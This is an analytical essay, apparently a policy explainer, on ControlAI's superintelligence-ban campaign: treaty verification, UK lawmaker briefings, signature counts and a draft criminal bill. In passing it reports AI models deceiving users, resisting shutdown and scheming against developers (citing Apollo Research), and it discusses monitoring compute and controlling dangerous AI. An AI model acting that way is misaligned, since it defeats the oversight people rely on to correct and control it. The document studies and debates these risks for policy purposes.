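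A better precedent is the arms treaty most associated with "trust but verify", a phrase Miotti borrows. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles and let each other's inspectors into their bases. The treaty lasted longer than the 20 years ControlAI wants, although the two sides distrusted each other throughout. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. However, both sides already had large arsenals, so hiding a few missiles would not have given either a decisive advantage.

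Even if Beijing signed in good faith, it might struggle to enforce the treaty at home. *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators that are independent of political decisions, but Chinese regulators work within ministries led by the Communist Party, and local officials often have their own reasons to protect a successful company. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until the central government sent in its own inspectors. China's civil nuclear industry is a more hopeful example, because international inspectors work there alongside Chinese agencies that aren't independent either. A treaty may therefore need competent regulators and outside inspection more than it needs independent regulators.

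China's incentives could also change. It can't yet make the most advanced chips at scale, so losing access to foreign ones would hurt. Once it can, export controls will be a weaker threat, and its decision to stay in the treaty will depend more on whether its leaders believe superintelligence is dangerous.

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting produced a limit on training, an inspection system or a ban on superintelligence. The Lima agreement shows that the two governments can agree on a rule about human control, though it was a much smaller concession than giving up a race for superintelligence would be.

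### Can anyone check what a data centre is doing?

Checking compliance starts with finding the computers, which is fairly easy at present. Miotti points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and that most of the leading designs come from Nvidia. The largest data centres use as much power as a small city and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025.

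However, a satellite can't show whether the chips inside a building are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore treats locating compute as a separate problem from showing that known compute isn't being used for a large training run. It also considers how to confirm that a model's test results are genuine. The paper assumes substantial political will, so it doesn't address how a government could reach an agreement with a country that lacks it.

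In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how AI models are trained. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, and the developer would hand over a record of the training. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of it, and if the record was false, their results wouldn't match the snapshots. The method needs chips that the developer can't tamper with, and inspectors have to know about all the chips, because they can't check training on a hidden cluster. Companies would also have to let foreigners examine some of their most valuable secrets, or trust a technical scheme to keep those secrets hidden during the check.

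Later proposals specify much of what the blueprint states only in general terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), the full text of MIRI's proposal, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of ControlAI's licensing threshold. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach the training limit, so anyone cheating would have to hide either a lot of chips or a very long run. A technical body with staff from the member countries would check compliance, and the coalition would start with transparency and confidence-building before moving to the full agreement. Inspectors would have a harder job under the slower timetable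 that Kokotajlo, Larsen and their co-authors proposed in July 2026, because some progress towards superintelligence would be legal and inspectors would have to judge whether it was too fast.

Because monitoring chips doesn't stop algorithms from improving, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how an international body could verify a ban on certain research. This includes research into training a model across many scattered sites, which would make cheating harder to detect. The paper doesn't say where to draw the line between banned and permitted research. That would be the hardest part to negotiate, because inspectors would be looking for ideas and experiments, and a researcher can develop many ideas and run many experiments with a modest computer. Inspections strict enough to find them would put under surveillance many scientists who had no intention of building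 superintelligence.

Miotti expects algorithms to improve over the coming decade and chips to become smaller and more efficient. He thinks the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor within a few years, and he concludes that countries should act now. But if monitoring could fail that soon, a treaty signed tomorrow would face the same problem long before its 20 years were up, unless it also slowed research on algorithms and chips. Wood is more optimistic, because he expects narrow AI systems to improve monitoring at least as fast as training methods improve.

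### Who would control the joint laboratory?

GUARD would have a legal monopoly on the most advanced AI research, which would end the race among companies but also create a single target for anyone who wants to control the technology. A government could put pressure on its own nationals on the staff, steal the models or, if the laboratory was on its territory, seize the building with soldiers. Wood warns of what he calls the "Oligarch Control Problem", in which a few people control AI that can do almost all jobs. He argues that even decent people in that position would have strong incentives to put their own security ahead of everyone else's, for fear of what the others might do. He was writing mainly about the owners of AI companies, but the officials in charge of GUARD would face the same temptation.

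The blueprint's answer is to separate the powers. The commission sets the limits, GUARD works within them, the tribunal settles disputes, and many countries share the benefits. It is also reasonable to compare GUARD with the present arrangement, in which a handful of private companies make the decisions and no foreign government has a vote. These safeguards would probably be enough against a reckless director or a small member state, but they would be much weaker if the two strongest members agreed to use GUARD for their own ends, or if one of them ignored the tribunal, which would have no army to enforce its rulings.

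Another question is whether the laboratory should exist at all. Wood makes the best case for it, arguing that a pause may not last, and that if someone is going to build superintelligence eventually, a carefully chosen international team would be safer than whichever rogue group gets there first. He still prefers to start with a pause, because even a careful team could lose control of what it built. MAGIC, with its monopoly on building advanced AI, was closer to the international team he would postpone. GUARD falls between that and a pause, and its danger would depend mostly on how high the commission set its limit.

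### What Phase 2 would have to achieve

Phase 2 is meant to supply the measurements and predictions that Phase 0 has to do without. *A Narrow Path* calls for a science of intelligence, which would let developers predict a system's abilities before switching it on, and a metrology, or science of measurement, for intelligence. Engineers could limit the pressure in a steam boiler once they had a gauge and knew at what pressure the metal would burst, but AI developers have no equivalent of either.

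The other part of the programme is AI that is safe by design. Engineers would first specify what a system must and must not do, then build it so that they could show beforehand that it would meet the specification. Phase 0's rule against unbounded AI already requires some of this evidence. Phase 2 is supposed to produce the knowledge that would let developers of general-purpose systems supply that evidence.

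The goal is transformative AI under human control, meaning AI that could change the economy as much as industrialisation did but couldn't overpower the people using it. That goal doesn't permit building superintelligence. Before anyone could sensibly relax the ban, scientists would need to be able to predict a system's abilities before building it, and engineers would need a method of control that worked even on systems more capable than they were. The treaty would also have to be strong enough to stop everyone else from treating the relaxed rule as a signal to race. If Yampolskiy is right, engineers will never have such a method of control, and the ban should be permanent.

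Scher and colleagues would likewise keep their agreement in force until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Wood is more specific about what to do in the meantime. His agreement would begin with a ban on particular steps towards superintelligence. If the science of intelligence went badly, countries could move to a pause on all significant improvements in AI. If it went well, they could let a single global body go further. This has the advantage of planning for failure, but such a pause would take away many of the benefits that had persuaded countries to join.

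The science could also undermine the ban. If a theory could predict which designs would produce a dangerous level of intelligence, a rogue laboratory could use it to choose which designs to try. Much of Phase 2 might therefore count as restricted research under a treaty like MIRI's, and would have to take place in secret or inside GUARD. Outside scientists would then struggle to check the results that governments would rely on to decide whether the ban could safely end. The members with the most advanced AI industries would gain the most from a finding that it could, and they would probably also have the most influence over the commission that made the finding.

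## How does ControlAI get lawmakers to sign?

*A Narrow Path* can only work if governments want it, and in 2024 few politicians had thought much about superintelligence. ControlAI responded with the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP), its method of briefing decision-makers and asking each for a public position. It tried the method on British lawmakers for a few months before publishing it. *The Direct Institutional Plan* also covers civil servants and journalists. ControlAI calls the plan "obvious even" and invites anyone to carry it out in their own country.

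### Why ask in the open?

ControlAI chose this method largely because it disliked the alternatives. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* criticises organisations that test AI models, such as METR, for leaving the hardest part of the problem to somebody else. METR looks for dangerous behaviour and reports what it finds, but nothing then obliges a company to stop. The DIP is meant to cover the whole problem, but it does so only because ControlAI counts national bans on superintelligence, and a treaty to enforce them, as part of the plan's success. Its staff cannot make ministers legislate, just as METR cannot make companies stop. ControlAI's briefings also rely on the testers' experiments as evidence.

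ControlAI is harsher about Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, the main funder in the effective altruism movement. It says the funder gave OpenAI a grant in return for a seat on its board. Open Philanthropy later spent heavily on organisations that place advisers in the American government, including more than $80 million on the think tank CSET. ControlAI thinks this leaves a few unelected people in control of a decision that belongs to everyone. It also thinks the approach can't grow, because people who share a goal end up competing for a limited number of influential jobs, whereas a public campaign can always approach another lawmaker or country.

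ControlAI also complains that for over a decade many people who feared extinction from AI admitted it to one another and played it down to governments. One of its examples is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential paper by Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei (now the head of Anthropic) and others. The paper treats accidents as a purely technical matter and never mentions extinction, though Christiano and Amodei have both discussed it at length elsewhere. ControlAI argues that if everyone who knows about a danger keeps quiet, their silence is the reason nobody deals with it.

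An open request has a practical advantage over private influence because anyone can check a lawmaker's public position, colleagues can cite it, and the lawmaker can't easily drop it without explaining why. But an adviser inside a ministry can help write the rules, which most of the lawmakers ControlAI briefs can't do.

ControlAI may not have had much choice, because it began with no contacts in Parliament and companies had far better access to ministers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers at the technology department had 314 documented meetings about AI with the AI industry and none with ControlAI. These figures come from an EA Forum evaluation co-written by lgonza of the Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI. The evaluation discloses that ControlAI staff helped found the group and that ControlAI commented on a draft, so it isn't independent.

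ControlAI publishes its request to lawmakers and the names of most who agree to it, but its briefings are private. It has also briefed the Prime Minister's office.

### From a cold email to a meeting

The evaluation describes five stages: cold outreach, a briefing, a signature, a public statement and action in Parliament. Most public information about the early stages comes from Leticia García Martínez, who leads the work with parliamentarians and has written two accounts of it.

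García Martínez started by looking for parliamentarians already interested in AI, but this was slow and reached few people, so she began writing to the rest. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) writes that more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. If nobody answers, she keeps writing, because she thinks busy politicians deal with whatever is at the top of their inbox. She says nobody has been angry with her for this and some have thanked her. At the end of a meeting, she tries to ask who else might be interested. She has also got meetings just by greeting people by name in the lobby.

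By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff alone. According to her *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, MPs made up 42% of the total, peers 35% and members of the devolved legislatures 22%. The devolved share had been just under a third among the first 70 or so, so the campaign was moving towards people who can vote on bills at Westminster.

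### What happens in a briefing?

Two people from ControlAI usually give each briefing, which lasts about 45 minutes. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through using ChatGPT for small jobs such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, though one staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have none, so hardly any office has someone who can follow the subject. Several people said that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

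She starts by showing the parliamentarian the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and its list of signatories. She explains who the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, points out the heads of the leading AI companies, and watches the parliamentarian read down the page. Some remark that even Bill Gates is on it. Once they are wondering why the people building AI would sign such a statement, she can tell them why. If she started by claiming that AI could kill everyone, they would naturally ask how, and she would have to make the case on her own authority, of which she says she has little.

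She starts by explaining how developers make AI, which she sums up as "grown, not built". Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when a model deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to. As evidence, she uses a 2024 paper by Apollo Research, a testing organisation, which found that leading models were capable of scheming against their developers. She also brings press cuttings, which parliamentarians often ask to keep. In another argument, she compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before the public uses them. She prefers memorable arguments because politicians who sign will have to explain the decision to constituents and colleagues.

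Some lawmakers suspect the company heads of exaggerating the danger to attract investment. She replies that the warnings also come from scientists such as Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and from employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. One parliamentarian assured her that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. She suggests asking in response whether boards always prevent harm. Others are defeatist and point out that governments haven't even got videos of suicides off the internet. She treats that as a reason to act before companies release a dangerous technology.

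She had no strong sense that the parties differed. It mattered more whether a lawmaker had a background in computer science, a child working in technology, or experience of problems that require countries to cooperate, such as environmental ones. Her advice includes wearing a suit and accepting coffee even when time is short, because a visitor who rushes through talking points seems to be selling something.

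This is a sensible way to use 45 minutes, but it persuades people largely by authority. Her advice deals with the suspicion that executives are exaggerating, but doesn't mention scientists such as Yann LeCun who think the fear is unfounded. A lawmaker who sees only the list of names will probably overestimate how far experts agree. A signature after such a meeting is good evidence that the lawmaker trusts the people on the list, but weaker evidence that he or she could defend the argument against an informed opponent.

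The request to sign also gives lawmakers something to do. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through to say that they could go home "very aware and still not know what to do", and García Martínez now brings up practical steps earlier. Parliamentarians are usually too polite to tell a visitor that her argument is foolish, so she judges their reaction by whether they sign, introduce her to colleagues or offer to sponsor an event.

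### What do signatories agree to?

The campaign statement is four sentences long. It opens by saying that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called for the world to prioritise reducing the risk of extinction from AI. This is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. ControlAI says its supporters recognise the extinction risk, but strictly speaking they have only affirmed that other people warned of it.

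Even so, this sentence was the hardest to get lawmakers to accept. When ControlAI first showed the text to MPs and staffers, they said nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". At times García Martínez believed them. ControlAI kept the word because the experts had used it themselves, and she now advises campaigners not to change a central message because of a few early reactions.

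The next sentence states that specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, helps the economy and public services. Few people would disagree, and signatories can point to it if they are accused of being against technology. The statement then makes its strongest claim, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It uses "would" rather than "could" and doesn't define superintelligence. A lawmaker worried about a hostile state using powerful AI could sign this as readily as one worried about AI escaping human control.

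In the last sentence, signatories ask the UK to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made this promise before the 2024 election, so a Labour MP can sign without opposing party policy, and an opposition member can sign to embarrass the government. The sentence does not specify what the regulation would require.

The statement doesn't call for a ban, so a lawmaker could sign it while wanting only compulsory safety tests. ControlAI does want a ban, and the two positions are easy to confuse because it displays its number of supporters on the same web page as a headline calling for superintelligence to be prohibited. *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025) reports that when the list passed 100 names in December 2025, Miotti told a reporter that countries should prohibit superintelligence.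 Most of the signatories may well agree with him, but we can't tell from the statement they signed.

Better evidence of support for a ban came in September 2026. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The milder campaign statement had 93 signatories at Westminster in May 2026. The two groups may include different people, but a ban seems able to attract most of the support that the statement did.

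The statement's wording doesn't appear to have changed. BGR, a technology news site, quoted the sentences about specialised and superintelligent AI in February 2025, and Friedman quoted them that December along with the request for regulation. Both quotations match the text on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page in May 2026. But García Martínez writes that as parliamentarians came to understand the issue, ControlAI's conversations with them turned more directly to prohibition.

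### How many have signed, and who are they?

ControlAI and the press have published several totals of lawmakers who have signed since early 2025. Miotti, writing as Andrea (2026), gives one in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, and a Fortune (2026) article gives the most recent. All of them include members of the devolved legislatures except possibly the earliest, which BGR describes only as a count of British lawmakers.

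| Date | Signatories | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 16 | BGR |
| Early 2025, within three months of the pilot's start | More than 20 | ControlAI |
| December 2025 | More than 100 | Friedman |
| January 2026 | More than 110 | Andrea |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 (93 at Westminster, 32 devolved) | lgonza |
| 30 July 2026 | More than 125 | Fortune |

García Martínez says the first few signatures were the hardest, because early supporters had no colleagues to point to. Signatures then rose steadily with the number of briefings. After 40 or 50 people had signed, growth sped up, because supporters introduced their colleagues and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. She calls the aim "common knowledge", meaning that lawmakers know about the risk and know that other lawmakers know.

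The totals support her account for 2025. A third of the roughly 70 parliamentarians she had briefed by mid-May, or about 23, had signed, and by early December the list had over 100 names. The rate rose from about two or three new names a month to more than ten. In early 2026 she wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster", but the list grew by only about five names a month between December and May, and by July it was still at "more than 125". Perhaps the staff were busy with amendments and bills by then, or the people who were easiest to persuade had already signed.

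ControlAI's published list from May 2026 has 120 different names, five fewer than the total. They are 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of devolved legislatures. The list doesn't give parties, but 25 of the MPs won their seats in 2024 for Labour, five for the Scottish National Party and three for the Conservatives. All four Green MPs and all four Plaid Cymru MPs elected that year are on the list. The Liberal Democrats, the Alliance Party and the SDLP have one each, and Reform UK has none.

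So the campaign is cross-party, but it has recruited only a small part of the large parties. The 25 Labour MPs who signed are about 6% of the Labour MPs elected. Some of them, such as John McDonnell and Rachael Maskell, also have little influence with the party's leaders. Labour suspended both for a time after they rebelled.

In the Lords, Conservatives are the largest group on the list. It also includes two bishops, a former defence secretary (Lord Browne) and a former minister for AI (Viscount Camrose). Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP, is the peer most closely associated with the campaign and, according to Fortune, is "leading the charge".

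Of the signatories from the devolved legislatures, 16 are from Scotland, nine from Wales and seven from Northern Ireland. Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May 2026, two days after the count of 125. Some of the 25 Scottish and Welsh signatories have probably left office since, and ControlAI's later totals may still include them.

### What does the 48.5% conversion rate measure?

ControlAI says that about half of the UK lawmakers it briefs then support the campaign. The more exact figure in lgonza's evaluation is 48.5%. This counts only politicians who weren't already supporters when they had their meeting. It excludes anyone who signed by email without a meeting, or in person before the meeting began.

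The evaluation reports a little over 160 meetings. If each had been with a different parliamentarian who hadn't yet signed, the rate would give about 78 signatures, 47 short of the total. The real gap is probably wider, because some meetings were follow-ups or involved only staff. ControlAI counted just over 150 UK parliamentarians briefed by June 2026, which would give about 73 signatures. So roughly two in five signatories must have signed without a briefing first, although according to the evaluation the signatures "came from" the meetings.

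The evaluation attributes five to ten signatures directly to emails from constituents. The remaining 40 or so people presumably signed after hearing from a colleague or in reply to an email from ControlAI. These signatures took very little staff time. But nobody from ControlAI had met with these people to explain the argument, so their signatures are weaker evidence of how well lawmakers understand it.

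The rate also rose over time, from one in three across the first 70 or so briefings to 48.5% across 160. For the rate to rise that much, about 60% of the later meetings must have led to a signature, unless some people briefed early on signed much later. García Martínez's pitch may have improved with practice. Later meetings also probably included more people whom a supporter had introduced, and they would have been easier to persuade.

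Even the most careful version of this figure covers only people who agreed to a meeting. Politicians who find the subject ridiculous can ignore the email, and ControlAI doesn't say how many did. By May 2026, about 7% of MPs had signed. The figure is not a good reason to expect that half of the others would sign if they met ControlAI.

Fewer lawmakers go on to the later stages. The evaluation counts 20 public statements about extinction risk that resulted from the briefings, so at most one signatory in six had made one. A handful of signatories have done much more, including taking part in debates, proposing the kill-switch amendment and introducing a bill. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) discusses the bill alongside a similar one in the United States.

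### Do emails from voters help?

ControlAI's website has tools that help people write to their representatives. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain had used them to send over 160,000 messages, according to the impact report. Most of the messages probably went to American politicians. Only about a quarter of the 200,000 people on ControlAI's mailing list live in the UK, and according to lgonza's evaluation, they sent just over 10,000 emails.

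ControlAI tells visitors to its website that lawmakers support the campaign partly because of "thousands of messages from people like you". That is hard to reconcile with an estimate of five to ten signatures, unless the emails work mostly indirectly. García Martínez thinks they do, by making MPs more aware of the issue before anyone asks them to sign. The timing is consistent with this, since the emailing grew mainly in the second half of 2025, when signatures were also growing fastest. But supporters were introducing their colleagues in the same months, and nobody has separated the two effects.

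The Torchbearer Community also trains volunteers with no advocacy experience to use the DIP, and ControlAI invites supporters to join local groups called Citizens Chapters. Volunteers could be valuable because an MP has more reason to meet a constituent than a lobbyist, and about three full-time staff can't cover 650 constituencies. The evaluation leaves the training programme for a later study, so there is no good evidence yet that volunteers get results similar to those of staff.

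### What do the polls show?

García Martínez also uses polls in her meetings to show lawmakers that their voters care about AI. The main one is a YouGov survey of about 2,300 British adults that ControlAI commissioned in January 2025. It found that 87% would require developers to prove their systems safe before release and 79% would create a UK regulator for AI. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) adds that 74% supported giving the regulator's job to the AI Safety Institute, 73% favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence" and 71% supported licences. TIME got the results first and reported them on 6 February in *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI* (Perrigo, 2025). ControlAI released the poll alongside its statement, which had its first 16 signatories, so coverage of one could help publicise the other.

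These majorities are large, but the wording of the questions matters. Someone could favour "halting the quick development" of superintelligence because they want it never to exist or because they want companies to go more slowly. Few people would tell a pollster that companies should release AI without proving it safe. A question that mentioned possible downsides, such as companies moving abroad, might well have produced smaller majorities.

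Polls like this also don't measure how much people care. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The finding appears in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. An MP who saw both results could reasonably conclude that neither supporting regulation nor ignoring it would lose votes.

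### Paying for videos

ControlAI has tried to raise public concern by paying people who already have an audience. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A single paid collaboration in 2025 drew 1.6 million, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of SciShow, Hank Green's popular science channel, drew 1.8 million. The impact report lists 14 videos made with creators who have a combined total of more than 20 million subscribers, though subscribers don't necessarily watch every video.

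The press report describes these payments as part of a wider effort by AI safety groups to recruit online creators. Most of the critics it quotes are attacking the movement as a whole. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has blamed "doomers" and their rhetoric for a Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home. Both men have a stake in the debate, since Sacks has launched an AI-focused political fund and Lehane works for a company that ControlAI wants to restrain.

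A stronger criticism comes from Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI. She argues that heavy funding of the opposing camps has polarised the field and made it harder for policymakers to respond, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. The report itself adds that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity.

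Miotti says there is a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that many people now get their information from online creators. This is a good reason to make videos, but it doesn't address the worry that viewers will get a one-sided account of what experts think. One of the videos is titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". García Martínez, by contrast, advises anyone who briefs lawmakers to speak carefully, admit uncertainty and avoid performing.

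Green said he wants to show his viewers a variety of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with both critics of AI hype and people who fear extinction. He leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so ControlAI's sponsorship at least reached an audience that wasn't already hearing its argument from him. It isn't known how many of those viewers live in Britain or have ever written to an MP.

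## What would ControlAI's superintelligence bill make illegal?

The campaign statement doesn't specify what binding regulation should require, but the draft bill that ControlAI later published, in September 2026, does. The bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence in the UK, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. It would also restrict precursors, meaning the computing power, AI capabilities and lines of research that ControlAI regards as steps towards superintelligence. The restrictions on precursors would affect companies first, because companies already do much of the work they cover.

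ControlAI says in its *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it wrote the text with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on the same subject on 8 September. A regulatory news notice from the day before, MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), names ControlAI as the drafter of the law he was about to propose.

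It is less clear whether Sobel's bill and ControlAI's draft have the same text. Stan calls Sobel's bill the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, while ControlAI's title adds the word "Security". UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists his motion simply as "Artificial superintelligence". A bill of this kind can start as little more than a title and a summary, and Parallel Parliament, a website that follows parliamentary business, notes that the MP may not have tabled a full text. Sobel doesn't appear to have published one. But the part of his bill's purpose that Stan quotes matches the opening of ControlAI's draft almost word for word, and *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, treats the two as the same bill. ControlAI's draft is therefore the best guide to what Sobel wants, though he could still change his bill.

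### What is an ASI system?

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines AI very broadly, as any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers didn't fully specify in advance. This includes a spam filter that learns as well as a chatbot. Under section 3, such a system is an artificial superintelligence system, or ASI system, if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

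The definition doesn't mention intelligence, so courts wouldn't have to measure it, a problem the blueprint leaves unsolved. A similar bill in the United States defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

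Section 3 also doesn't require an ASI system to act autonomously. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which describes an earlier proposal, defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security", among other things. Without that requirement, a program that could disable the police only if skilled foreign spies were using it might count as an ASI system. The definition is probably wider than ControlAI intended, since its argument has always been about systems that nobody controls.

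To convict someone of operating an ASI system, prosecutors would have to prove what the system could do, preferably without having it demonstrate those abilities. British firearms law also defines weapons by what they can do, and covers barrelled weapons that can fire a shot with more than one joule of energy. A technician can measure that on a bench, but there is no such test for the ability to defeat the intelligence services. Whether a system met the definition would also depend on the circumstances. A model that is harmless on an isolated computer might be dangerous with internet access, and a system could stop meeting the definition because the police had improved their defences.

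The restrictions on precursors are partly a way to avoid this difficulty, since prosecutors wouldn't have to wait for a finished ASI system. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel justifies acting so early with ControlAI's usual argument about control. If he is right, a law that applied only to finished systems would come too late. But restricting precursors also means that companies would mostly have to deal with the precursor definitions, so those need to be clearer than section 3.

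### Resources, skills and accelerants

A precursor resource is a measurable input essential to a process that contributes to superintelligence. The Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing and domestic security, would have to list compute as one and could add others. The draft defines compute as the capacity of chips and devices intended mainly for AI work, and sets no minimum amount.

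Precursor skills are capabilities that suggest a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list four. The first two are gaining unauthorised access to computer systems and manipulating people into actions that would foreseeably cause serious harm. The third is acquiring enough money, credit or revenue to pay for things like infrastructure, services or staff. The fourth is developing high-risk technology, which includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as well as "vehicles, robotic systems or unmanned systems capable of causing physical harm".

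A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill without meaningful human direction of the important steps. A person who just supplies equipment or carries out the system's instructions doesn't count as directing it. The definition of manipulation excludes opinions and other conduct that human rights law protects as free expression, so a chatbot that only changed people's political views would generally fall outside it.

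An accelerant is a research goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The only one the Home Secretary would have to list is automated AI research and development, the goal of having AI systems do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it decides or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research without a person having specified or approved them before each important stage.

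Under the draft, an AI could write most of a company's code, and even propose the experiments, as long as people approved the plan before each stage. The blueprint had left this unclear. But the section doesn't require people to understand what they approve, so a company might comply by having an engineer sign off on plans without understanding them. The draft is stricter on chip design than Miotti was in 2024, when he said that Nvidia could use AI to design chips. Section 6 covers the design of specialised AI hardware if the system doing it has material autonomy.

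ControlAI's draft drops the blueprint's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP and its licences. It also has no separate rules on AI that can break out of its environment or on systems whose abilities nobody can bound. Without licences, a cautious company could not get official approval for a project before starting it.

### Intention and recklessness

The main offence, in section 7, is intentionally doing things designed to develop an ASI system or to "facilitate" its development. Facilitating includes automated AI research and anything designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill. Someone could therefore commit the offence by trying to make an AI materially better at hacking, even if they didn't want to create a superintelligence. It would be no defence that the work was meant to be beneficial, followed a voluntary safety code or was a sideline of other research.

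A person can also commit the offence recklessly. Section 8 requires a substantial risk that the person's activities could develop an ASI system or facilitate its development. The person must also have failed to consider that risk properly, or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. Since a House of Lords judgment in 2003, recklessness in English criminal law has usually meant knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, but section 8 would also cover a developer who had never thought about the risk.

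Prosecutors wouldn't always have to prove that the risk was substantial. The court would presume that it was if the person's work had resulted in a material improvement in a precursor skill, or was materially connected with one. The draft doesn't make clear whether a defendant could rebut this presumption. The next subsection includes the words "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", but this one doesn't, so a prosecutor could argue that the presumption is final.

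The next subsection covers safety precautions, which the Home Secretary would have to set out in regulations under section 13. They would include screening dangerous material out of training data, making sure training doesn't reward the precursor skills, and managing related abilities that could carry over into those skills. Coding is one such ability, since a model that understands software well is better able to attack it. Breaking these rules would be an offence in itself, and if the breach was connected with the risk, it would normally also be enough to prove recklessness.

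A court would have to consider any extra precautions the developer had taken, except those designed to manage a superintelligence rather than prevent one. A company would get no credit for building an excellent secure facility for its model. This rule is consistent with ControlAI's belief that nobody can contain such a system. It also excludes the arguments about outside controls that companies can use in a safety case.

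Section 9 makes it an offence to intentionally deploy or operate an ASI system. Section 14 makes it an offence to engage in automated AI research or any other listed accelerant, which mostly repeats what section 7 forbids.

| Offence or breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Developing an ASI system or facilitating its development (section 7) | Life in prison; for a company, a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
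| Deploying or operating an ASI system (section 9) | The same |
| Engaging in a listed accelerant (section 14) | The same |
| Failing to take the required precautions (section 13) | A fine, with the amount and percentage left to the Home Secretary |
| Hiding or falsifying information | Two years in prison, a fine or both |
| Obstructing an inspector or ignoring an official notice | Two years in prison, a fine or both |
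| Failing to meet the monitoring duties for compute | A civil penalty with no stated maximum |

The company fine uses the same formula as the one in Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023. The prison sentence is harsher than in the American bill, which has a maximum of 20 years, according to Cappelletti.

### A coding model in London

Suppose a London laboratory with an annual turnover of £2 billion trains a model to write software. Tests show that the model can break into twice as many practice networks unaided as its predecessor, though the laboratory didn't set out to teach it to hack. The laboratory then has the model design its successor. For 100 days the model chooses the architecture, picks the training data and runs the experiments, while the staff approve a budget at the start and read a summary each week. Assume the Home Secretary has already made all the necessary regulations.

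The hacking improvement alone wouldn't make the laboratory guilty of the intentional offence, because it hadn't designed its work to produce that improvement. The reckless offence is a bigger concern. Most experts would call a doubling a meaningful increase, so the court would presume a substantial risk, and the case would depend on whether a reasonable laboratory would have carried on. If the laboratory had screened its training data as required, tested the model early and paused when it saw the results, it would have a good defence. If it had skipped the screening to save time, it would probably lose, and would also have committed the section 13 offence unless it had a reasonable excuse.

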